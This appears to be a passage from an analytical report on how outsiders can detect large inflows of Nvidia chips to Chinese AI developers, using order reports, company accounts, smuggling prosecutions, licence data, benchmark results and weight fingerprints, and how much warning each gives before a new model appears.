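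Prepayments may give an earlier signal. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan and would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for computing equipment and services. The prepayments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan, enough to buy nearly 480,000 H200s at the official price. Tencent did not say how much was for Nvidia chips, and some may have been for Chinese chips or rented capacity. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that the company expects such payments to fall now that it has secured long-term contracts. Spending could therefore fall later even as deliveries increase.

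Executives sometimes reveal more in their remarks than in the figures. In late 2025, Tencent said a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business, because it kept its AI chips for its own use. A year later, it said it was devoting more computing power to renting chips to customers. This suggests that the shortage had eased, though the company did not say whether it had more Nvidia chips, more Chinese chips or more rented capacity.

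ByteDance and DeepSeek are private companies, so they do not publish comparable accounts. Outsiders have to rely on leaks and suppliers' figures for ByteDance, one of the two known recipients of the summer deliveries. ByteDance is one of China's largest buyers of AI chips, but it can receive a consignment without being named in any regular public record.

### When to act on an early report

An early report can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a government has a possible response, such as checking a supplier or stopping shipments. Let B be the benefit of responding if the influx is real, K the cost of responding to a false alarm, and p the probability that the report is correct. Responding is worthwhile if

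p > K/(B + K)

If responding to a false report does a ninth as much harm as responding to a correct one does good, the government should respond to any report with more than a 10% chance of being correct. If the harm and the good are equal, the chance should be more than 50%. Asking a cloud company about a new customer usually does little harm if the report is false, whereas stopping all chip sales to a country does more.

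The right value of p for an order report is uncertain. The H20 approvals of 2025 and the H200 deliveries promised for February 2026 were both false alarms about timing, while the report of July 2026 was roughly right. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, and journalists probably write more about large orders than about small deliveries. If we assume that one report in three is correct, the odds are 1 to 2. If server prices then fall, and such a fall is three times as likely with an influx as without one, the odds rise to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. With a threshold of 50% for an expensive response, neither piece of evidence would justify one alone, but together they would.

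This calculation works only if the sources are independent. CNA, Financial Express and The Vanguard USA all mention the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, but they count as one source because all three rely on the same Reuters report, which cites two unnamed people. Nvidia's and Tencent's accounts are better checks on each other, since the seller and the buyer keep separate books.

Waiting for certainty reduces false alarms but leaves fewer possible responses. By the time Nvidia published its results in November, ByteDance and Tencent had already held the first 20,000 H200s for about three months.

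## Model releases and capability measurements

A new model is usually the last public sign of a compute influx. Tests can show that its developer has reached a new level of capability, but not which chips made that possible or when they arrived. In 2026, independent testers published results on leading Chinese models about one to five weeks after release. An observer who waits for those results has a negative warning time, because the model is already out.

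### From release to independent results

Developers usually publish test scores with a new model, but they choose the tests themselves. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, run their own tests.

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It covered R1, an update of R1 and the newer V3.1, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1 had been out for more than eight months by then. CAISI was much faster with DeepSeek V4 Pro, publishing its results a week after the model's release (CAISI, 2026).

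The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their results were public before the weights' planned release on 27 July, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026). The best evidence of how quickly Epoch AI covers new models is a data set dated 1 September 2026, which already included a DeepSeek model from 13 August.

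| Model | Tester | Release | Results | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | CAISI | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 6 November 2025 | Tested in November 2025 | Up to 24 for testing |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June 2026 | 8–17 July 2026 or later | 22–31 or more |
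| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | 16 July 2026 | By 27 July 2026 | At most 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Epoch AI | 13 August 2026 | By 1 September 2026 | At most 19 |

The date for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is uncertain. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's stock-market value on 17 July, so the later date, and therefore the longer delay, is more likely.

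Some rankings appear sooner than government tests, but they can give the wrong impression. Within hours of its launch, Kimi K3 reached first place on the coding leaderboard of the ranking site Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The government tests of its cyber abilities included 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing in these tasks, while leading US models succeeded in 20. An official who protects computer networks would do better to wait the extra week or so for the government tests.

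### How far behind Chinese models are

Most recent estimates put Chinese models or open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) four to eight months behind the best American ones, but the estimates compare different things. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open with closed models from any country. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports CAISI's overall verdict on DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's estimate, reported by NDTV, apparently covers only cyber tasks. The newest comparison in the table comes second-hand from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

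| What the estimate compares | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and US models on the ECI since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 points | Edwards and Emberson |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, several subjects | About 8 months | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.2 and US models, several subjects | 6 months | CAISI |
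| GLM-5.2 and US models, cyber tasks | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | 4–7 months | NDTV |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months | Tom's Hardware |

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. These figures are consistent with a gap of several months. Scores on many tests rise slowly, so two models can have similar scores even if the weaker one came out half a year later.

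scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that a gap in months also depends on which American model is used for comparison. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI. The last US record-holder below that score came out 5.3 months before Kimi K3, and the first one above it came out 4.4 months before. Epoch AI's trend line for the best models passed the same score 5.1 months before Kimi K3's release. Measurement error matters more here than the choice of method. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a gap of three to seven months.

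The gap in points can be just as confusing. Edwards and Emberson's average gaps are four months and 8 points, but at the current rate of 14 points a year, the best models take almost seven months to gain 8 points.

Testers also change their scales, so only scores from the same edition of an index are comparable. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Intelligence Index of the company Artificial Analysis in August 2026, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The best Chinese score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime.

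Sources also disagree about how the gap is changing. CAISI concluded in May that it was widening, while Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. AISI had estimated a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its measure the gap had narrowed. An influx of chips that advanced Chinese models by two or three months could easily go unnoticed among such differences.

### How large a jump must be to stand out

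The ECI allows a rough estimate of how much a new shipment of chips might improve a model. The scale assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Suppose also that the index rises equally with every doubling of the two combined, and that nothing else contributes. Compute and efficiency together then grow 15-fold a year, and m times as much training compute adds

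gain = 14 · ln(m) / ln(15)

Doubling compute adds 3.6 points, equal to about three months of progress at the frontier. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three times, ln(50) replaces ln(15) in the calculation, and compute accounts for less of the improvement.

| Increase in training compute | Gain with threefold efficiency growth | Gain with tenfold efficiency growth |
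|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 3 times | 5.7 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 times | 12 points | 8.2 points |

A doubling of compute is hard to detect with measurements this imprecise. The 90% interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, spans about 5 points. Models also scatter around the trend. For the next record-holder in mid-August 2026, the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% range was 5.4 points above the trend line. To exceed that through compute alone, a developer would need about 2.8 times the compute the trend implies, or 4.5 times if efficiency grows at the faster rate.

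The effect of a shipment therefore depends on how much compute its owner already has. For a company with 10,000 similar chips, 10,000 H200s would double its compute and add about 3.6 points. For a company with 100,000 such chips, the same shipment would add half a point, which no current test could detect.

Checking the formula against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute gives mixed results. OpenAI released GPT-5 and a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in the same week of August 2025. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much compute and scored 10.4 points higher. The formula predicts a gap of 13.4 points with threefold efficiency growth and 9.3 with tenfold, so it works reasonably well for these two models.

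Compute is a poor predictor of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when the models come from different companies. xAI's Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute as a Qwen3 reasoning model that Alibaba released in the same month, July 2025. Grok 4 should therefore have scored at least 16 points higher, but it scored only about 2 points higher. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but no plausible correction to it would explain so large a shortfall. The ECI therefore cannot be used to calculate how many chips an unfamiliar developer has.

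Epoch AI's capability scores are more useful for comparing Chinese models with earlier Chinese models. Between R1 in January 2025 and Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, 11 Chinese models in Epoch AI's data either set or extended the national record. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 9.5 points a year, and no score is more than 1.9 points from it. The line predicts a score of 153.2 for mid-July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 4.1 points more, and even the lower end of its 90% interval is above the line.

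Kimi K3 is therefore a good candidate for a capability jump. If compute alone caused the jump, Moonshot would have used 2.2 to 3.2 times as much as the trend implies. But Qwen3.7-Max was already above the trend line, so Chinese progress may have sped up earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released 17 days after Kimi K3, was also above the line, by 2.8 points. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from something several Chinese companies share, rather than from a delivery of chips to one of them.

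### Whether new chips caused the jump

Kimi K3's performance has several competing explanations. The White House claims that Moonshot trained the model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, which would fit an influx of compute. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. American developers suspect distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

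Distillation is common. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and found evidence of training on American models' answers, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

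Post-training can also produce a large jump in capability with little extra compute. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points higher than its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which was released 25 days earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1's total training compute was less than a fifth larger than V3's. By the formula, that increase should have added less than one point.

More efficient software has the same effect as more chips. Z.ai reports that improvements to its system made reinforcement learning for GLM-5.3 more than 2.3 times as fast from start to finish, according to SemiAnalysis. Nobody outside the company could distinguish this speedup from one achieved by buying 2.3 times as many chips for the same work.

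Part of a jump in benchmark scores may not reflect real progress. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that many AI companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they are behind. Unpublished tests partly correct for this. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have seen.

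The argument that software can make up for weaker chips predates these models. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent had trained on H20 chips that were then legal to sell to China. Tencent used only part of the model for each piece of text, stored numbers in a shorter format and divided the model efficiently among many chips. The paper concluded that such methods had eroded the advantage the United States hoped to gain from its export controls.

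One argument is that software helps a company use its chips better but does not remove the need for them. In 2025, DeepSeek failed to train its next model on Huawei chips and had to delay it, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* reports that the company eventually used Nvidia hardware for training. Gupta said it was only "a matter of time" before leading models came from Huawei chips.

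The best evidence from 2026 concerns the November rule against renting Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot released major models six months apart, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that this interval could grow to 12 months or more if the company lost all its foreign computing capacity, and that Chinese data centres could not replace that capacity. Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, could be delayed from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. According to The Business Times, Moonshot also abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

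This is strong evidence of the companies' expectations but weaker evidence of actual effects. The rule took effect on 19 November and gives existing operators 90 days to get a licence, so most of the predicted delay had not happened yet. Better protection against distillation was also slowing both companies. A source quoted in SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄* described an internal DeepSeek estimate that a complete end to distillation would widen its gap to the best US models from 3–6 months to 9 months. Losing access to other models' answers could therefore delay DeepSeek about as much as a substantial loss of compute.

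Both sides of the dispute are probably partly right, since chips limit how large a model a company can train and how often, while software and distillation strongly affect how good the model is. The size and date of a release may therefore be better evidence of an influx of chips than its benchmark score. If Moonshot released a much larger Kimi K4 in early 2027 despite the rule, it would be reasonable to ask where the compute came from, though Moonshot might have finished most of the training before it lost access.

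### Hardware clues and changes in service

Developers sometimes disclose which chips they used. Tencent said in the documentation published with Hunyuan-Large that it had used H20s. The disclosure came later for GameGen-O, another Tencent project, which the company announced in September 2024. Two months after the announcement, a paper by the same researchers on what appears to be the same project mentioned eight H100s. Such disclosures are voluntary, and a company that uses banned chips has good reason not to make them.

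NVIDIA's web page for Kimi K3 mentions Blackwell chips only as hardware on which customers can run the model, so it is not evidence of how Moonshot trained it.

Published training code can narrow the possibilities. Gupta and colleagues tried to identify Tencent's chips from code alone:

1. The code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which ruled out AMD.
2. It used a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, which ruled out older chips.
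3. It let chips in different servers exchange data directly, a feature Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips, which ruled out graphics cards for games.

The code narrowed the hardware to a few types of data-centre chip but could not distinguish the legal H20 from the banned H100. Code also does not show how many chips a company has or when it received them. Because companies usually publish code with the model or later, it can help explain a jump in capability but gives little warning of one.

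A developer that uses new chips to answer customers can cut prices, raise usage limits or respond faster within weeks of installation, long before it finishes a new model. Customers notice such differences. According to eWeek, a Beijing start-up chose a competitor in 2025 because DeepSeek's model was "too slow". An analyst could measure a service's speed and price every day at little cost.

Price cuts and faster responses are plausible but weak signs that a company has received new chips. A price cut may also result from more efficient software, competition or a company's willingness to lose money. The most convincing sign would be an existing model that suddenly became faster for many users without an update or a fall in demand. Even that would show only that the company had more capacity for inference. If it used every new chip for training, customers would see no change until the new model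 came out.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these measurements depend on access to the model, which China may restrict. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses three possible futures for a Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos: the developer might release it normally, ministries and trusted companies might get it first, or the state might keep it secret.

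The four contributors informally put the chance of secrecy at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. They note that China has a long history of secret strategic projects and that a model is easier to hide than a factory. But the country has few leading AI researchers, many of whom know one another and have worked abroad, so a secret project might be hard to staff without anyone noticing.

Partial secrecy could mislead outsiders more than complete secrecy. In one ChinaTalk scenario, the government uses the full model while the public gets a version with deliberately weakened cyber abilities. Independent testers would measure the public version correctly and still underestimate what China could do. Z.ai has already taken a much smaller step in this direction by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of cyber risks, though customers could use the model through its online service. During such a delay,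 outsiders also can't search the weights for traces of the chips used in training.

If a developer never releases its model, outsiders usually cannot calculate warning time even afterwards, because they seldom learn when internal use began. Evidence of the chips, such as export records or leaked orders, may then be the only warning they get before someone uses the model against them.

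## Past influxes traced from chips to models

The press reported large Chinese orders for Nvidia chips more than 16 months before DeepSeek-V3 came out. But nobody outside DeepSeek knew how many chips the company had used until it published the model. The table traces that influx and three others. Most arrival dates are unknown, but warning time runs from recognition to release, so calculating it often doesn't require them.

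| Influx | First public sign | Arrival | First credible count | First model plausibly due to the chips | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | November 2022 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | December 2024, for DeepSeek only | DeepSeek-Coder, November 2023; DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | For V3, 505 days from the order report, none from the count |
| H20 | February 2025 | About January to April 2025 | May 2025 | None identified | Unknown |
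| Banned Blackwell chips, smuggled or rented | December 2025 | Unknown | November 2026, a rough estimate | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 135 days from a press report, −202 from technical evidence |
| H200 | December 2025 | Mostly from mid-July 2026 | August 2026 | None identified by early December 2026 | Still open |

### The A800, the H800 and DeepSeek-V3

After the first US chip controls of October 2022, Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell just within the limits. They calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Reuters reported the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in March 2023, so the public knew early on that Chinese companies could buy them.

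On 9 August 2023, the Financial Times reported the first large number: Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, were due in 2023, and the other $4 billion worth in 2024.

Most of the second part was blocked before it could arrive. In October 2023, Washington tightened its rules to stop Nvidia from selling chips designed to fall just below the thresholds, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The government published the rule on 17 October and told Nvidia six days later that it applied immediately to the A800 and H800. In November, Tencent told investors that it had stockpiled enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model.

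DeepSeek was not among the four companies in the order report. Its January 2024 paper on DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, mentioned clusters of A100s and H800s but did not give their size. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released V3 with a technical report that gave the first count, 2,048 H800s used to train the model. The report gives the work in GPU-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour, so dividing by 2,048 chips and 24 hours gives the training time in days.

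| Stage | GPU-hours | Days on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54.2 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 2.4 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 |

These figures exclude earlier research and trial runs. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* roughly estimates, from the model's size and the amount of training data, that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which agrees with DeepSeek's number.

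Warning time for V3 depends on what an observer needed to know.

| What an observer could know | From | Warning time for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips | 9 August 2023 | 505 days |
| DeepSeek had H800s | 25 January 2024 | 336 days |
| DeepSeek had used 2,048 of them for V3 | 26 December 2024 | 0 days |
| DeepSeek might have about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation | 31 January 2025 | −36 days |

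The 505 days overstate how long it takes to turn chips into models. Nvidia had to stop selling the H800 14 months before V3 came out, and the training run took only two months, so the chips must have spent much of the time on other work. DeepSeek-Coder, for example, came out on 2 November 2023, only 85 days after the order report and 84 days before the paper that mentioned its hardware.

The last row of the table comes from a dispute about DeepSeek's total stock of chips. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. A week later, SemiAnalysis also put the total at about 50,000, but of several types, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. In June, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia maintained that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s.

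DeepSeek's figure and the SemiAnalysis estimate can both be correct, because 2,048 is the number of chips in one training run and 50,000 is an estimate of all the chips the company could use. A company with only 2,048 H800s would need all of them for 57 days to repeat the run. With 10,000, it could do four such runs at once and still have chips left for experiments. An observer who took 2,048 for DeepSeek's whole stock would therefore have predicted too late a date for its next models.

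### H20 purchases before the April 2025 licence requirement

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has only about 15% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but slightly faster memory. This makes it much better suited to inference than to training a new base model.

Demand for Nvidia's H20 chip rose after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Reuters reported in late February that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had greatly increased their H20 orders, and on 2 April The Information reported that Chinese orders for the first three months of the year totalled at least $16 billion. A week later, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip. Nvidia made this public on 15 April.

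Nvidia gave a reliable figure on 28 May, when it reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the restriction, or 29% of the reported orders. At the press-reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, those sales would amount to 307,000 to 383,000 H20s, or roughly 46,000 to 57,000 H100-equivalents.

Outsiders therefore knew purchases were rising while the chips were still being delivered, but they got a count only 7 to 17 weeks after the sales. The influx then stopped, and H20 sales were still negligible in the quarter to October 2025.

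Nobody appears to have tied a particular model to the H20 purchases. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models at the end of April 2025, but training must have started before many of the chips arrived. The capability data show no jump either, since record-setting Chinese models stayed close to their trend line until May 2026. Progress might still have been slower without the H20s, but a steady trend cannot show by how much.

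A model's weights can also indicate which chips it was first trained on, because a chip's core count affects the random numbers with which training starts. Within Nvidia's Hopper generation, the H20 has 78 active processor cores, while the H800, H100 and H200 each have 132. Unemployment Labs attributes the Hopper pattern in Chinese models to the three chips with 132 cores, which suggests that the models with this pattern did not start on H20s. Companies could still have used H20s to post-train them, because post-training begins with existing weights.

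Without an identifiable model, there is no warning time to calculate. The H20s most likely let Chinese companies serve more customers, which might have freed other chips for training.

### Smuggling cases in American courts

Court records often show when smuggled chips were shipped, and US Department of Justice announcements show when the public found out. The table gives four cases from 2025 and 2026. Most of the details are prosecutors' allegations, though one defendant in the Texas case has pleaded guilty.

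| Where prosecutors brought the case | Shipments | Amount | Made public | Months from shipment to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | October 2022–July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips | 5 August 2025 | Less than 1 to 34 |
| Florida | October 2024–January 2025 | 400 A100s | 20 November 2025 | 10–14 |
| Texas | October 2024–May 2025 | At least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | 8 December 2025 | 6–14 |
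| New York | Late April–mid-May 2025 | About $510 million worth of servers | 19 March 2026 | 10–11 |

In the largest case, in New York, prosecutors charged three people associated with the American server manufacturer Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China, according to Business Standard. Of that, the indictment gives a narrow range of dates only for $510 million worth of servers.

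That part alone could have been enough to train a leading Chinese model. Unemployment Labs puts the cost of an installed Blackwell chip at about $70,000, so $510 million would pay for about 7,300 of them. It estimates that the final training run for Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. A developer that promptly began training on the diverted servers could have finished a run of that size months before the public learned of the shipments. The charges concern how the servers reached China, not what anyone trained on them.

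The government often knows earlier than the public. In the Florida case, law enforcement stopped two further consignments before the charges became public. In the Texas case, the defendant pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and the Justice Department announced the plea 59 days later. The delays in the table are therefore upper limits for officials with access to the investigation.

Authorities do not always act quickly on their suspicions, though. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that US authorities began investigating the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. They did not put the company on a trade blacklist until late November 2026, according to Business Standard. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

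Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but according to a congressional summary, its lawyer Tim Teter testified that it made the decision in October 2025. Teter also said that Nvidia may not have told its customers in South-East Asia about the decision, and that some of them may have continued to supply Megaspeed after Nvidia's own sales stopped.

Small purchases sometimes become public much faster. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported on 14 November that a university procurement notice of 21 October listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each. But a two-chip purchase provides almost no evidence about China's total supply.

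The four court cases include only smuggling that investigators discovered. Undiscovered shipments have no disclosure date, so the cases cannot establish how long smuggling usually stays hidden, and the typical delay is probably longer than the table suggests.

### Blackwell chips identified from the models

Unemployment Labs published a study on 12 November 2026 that found traces of banned Blackwell chips in the weights of Chinese models. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies match the Hopper generation.

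Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains the method. Before training, software fills a new model with random numbers, splitting the work among the chip's processor cores. Hopper chips of the relevant types have 132 cores and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so the same starting instruction produces a different arrangement of numbers for each core count. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original arrangement. The researchers recreated many possible arrangements and looked for one that matched those traces.

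The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Among about 6 trillion possible combinations, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma (sigma measures how far a result exceeds random variation). The main evidence for the six models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The pattern shows which chips created a model's initial weights, but it is an inference that the same chips trained the model. The pattern also does not show whether a company smuggled the chips into China or rented them abroad, which was generally legal at the time. Specially configured AMD chips could produce the same pattern, though the researchers ruled this out for one DeepSeek model and consider it very unlikely for the other five.

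Warning time can be calculated for DeepSeek V4. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using banned Blackwell chips to develop its next model, and a US official told Reuters something similar in February. DeepSeek released the model on 24 April 2026.

| Evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips | Date | Warning time for V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Press report with unnamed sources | 10 December 2025 | 135 days |
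| US official's claim to Reuters | Late February 2026 | About 60 days |
| Pattern in the weights | 12 November 2026 | −202 days |

Anyone who believed the first report had more than four months of warning, but waiting for technical proof meant being almost seven months late. The press report may also have come before the main training run. If the larger V4 model trained for two to three months and DeepSeek then needed at least six weeks to release it, training began by 13 January at the latest, or by 13 December if it took the full three months.

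Moonshot may have revealed its new hardware about six weeks before it released Kimi K3, when it published Kimi K2.7-Code. Unemployment Labs found that K2.7-Code contains a small Blackwell component added to an older Hopper model. An analyst who had known the method and tested this model immediately would have had up to six weeks of warning before K3. Now that the method is public, similar evidence could appear within days of a release, but only if the developer publishes the weights and the new chips have a different number of cores from the old ones.

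### The H200 from permission to the stockpile

The H200 case has the most complete public record, because the US government, Beijing and Nvidia all had to approve or carry out the sales. The table lists the main events in the order they became public. Some of the numbers are for orders or permits rather than delivered chips.

| Made public | Event | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump permits sales to approved Chinese companies | – |
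| January 2026 | Press reports give the size of Chinese orders | About 2 million |
| 15 January | The US publishes its rule for case-by-case licences | – |
| Late January | Beijing conditionally clears three companies after blocking the chips at customs | More than 400,000 |
| 24 February | A US official tells Congress that Nvidia has not sold any | 0 |
| May | About ten Chinese companies have US clearance, but none has received a chip | 0 |
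| July | Beijing is reportedly ready to allow limited purchases | Fewer than 200,000 |
| 14 July | A US official tells Congress that exports are minimal | "Very few" |
| 18 August | ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000 | About 20,000 |
| Early November | Chips are waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| 17 November | Nvidia reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales and says it has stopped shipping | At most about 89,000 |
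| 19 November | A congressional committee publishes licence data | 879,000 approved |

The January order and clearance figures come from The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Beijing was the main obstacle in the following months. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that the Chinese government was not letting companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic ones. This had begun to change by 9 July, and analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

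Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" had been shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). If he was right, most of the 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received arrived after that date. The Financial Times reported the deliveries on 18 August, so the detection lag for most of these chips was 35 days or less.

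The warning time for the new H200s is still unknown. By 3 December, 107 days after the August report, nobody had publicly identified a model trained on them. If the first such model is still to come, the warning time will be longer than 107 days. But ByteDance or Tencent may already have used the chips to improve a released model without saying so. Examining the model's weights would not show whether they had, because the H200 leaves the same pattern as the H800 and H100.

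The deliveries were also large enough for a serious training run. Kimi K3's training run is equivalent to an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips. Those chips are about two and a half times as fast as an H200 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the same run would need 5,000 to 7,500 H200s. ByteDance and Tencent each received more than that.

Licence data could have indicated the possible scale of the influx earlier. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the US government had approved more than 879,000. The approvals covered December 2025 to May 2026 and included AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. They became public 172 days after that period ended, and almost a year after it began.

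Even a prompt release would not have shown how many chips reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". The data also contradict press reports of the limit for each buyer. The Next Web notes that Bloomberg gave a limit of 75,000 chips per company and the Financial Times 100,000, but Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent. The limit may have applied to each licence, or some of the approved chips may not have been H200s.

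The US Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed sales conditions in early 2026, according to the congressional summary of Teter's testimony on 2 December. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies for comments. The buyers could therefore have started preparing data halls months before the chips came, which would shorten conversion time. The public learned of these consultations only in December.

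### Why Nvidia's sales do not match the stockpile

Most of the H200 numbers are consistent because they describe successive steps, and fewer chips passed each one. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, Washington approved 879,000, Beijing was reportedly willing to admit fewer than 200,000, and known deliveries to the mainland were in the tens of thousands. The exception is the stockpile in Hong Kong, which is far larger than the number of chips Nvidia appears to have sold.

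At the reported $27,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would amount to at most about 89,000 H200s. The number may be lower because, as Financial Express points out, the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products. At least 511,000 of the 600,000 chips are therefore not included in these sales, and they would be worth $13.8 billion at the same price.

A lower price cannot explain the difference, because Nvidia would have had to charge about $4,000 per chip, less than a sixth of the reported price.

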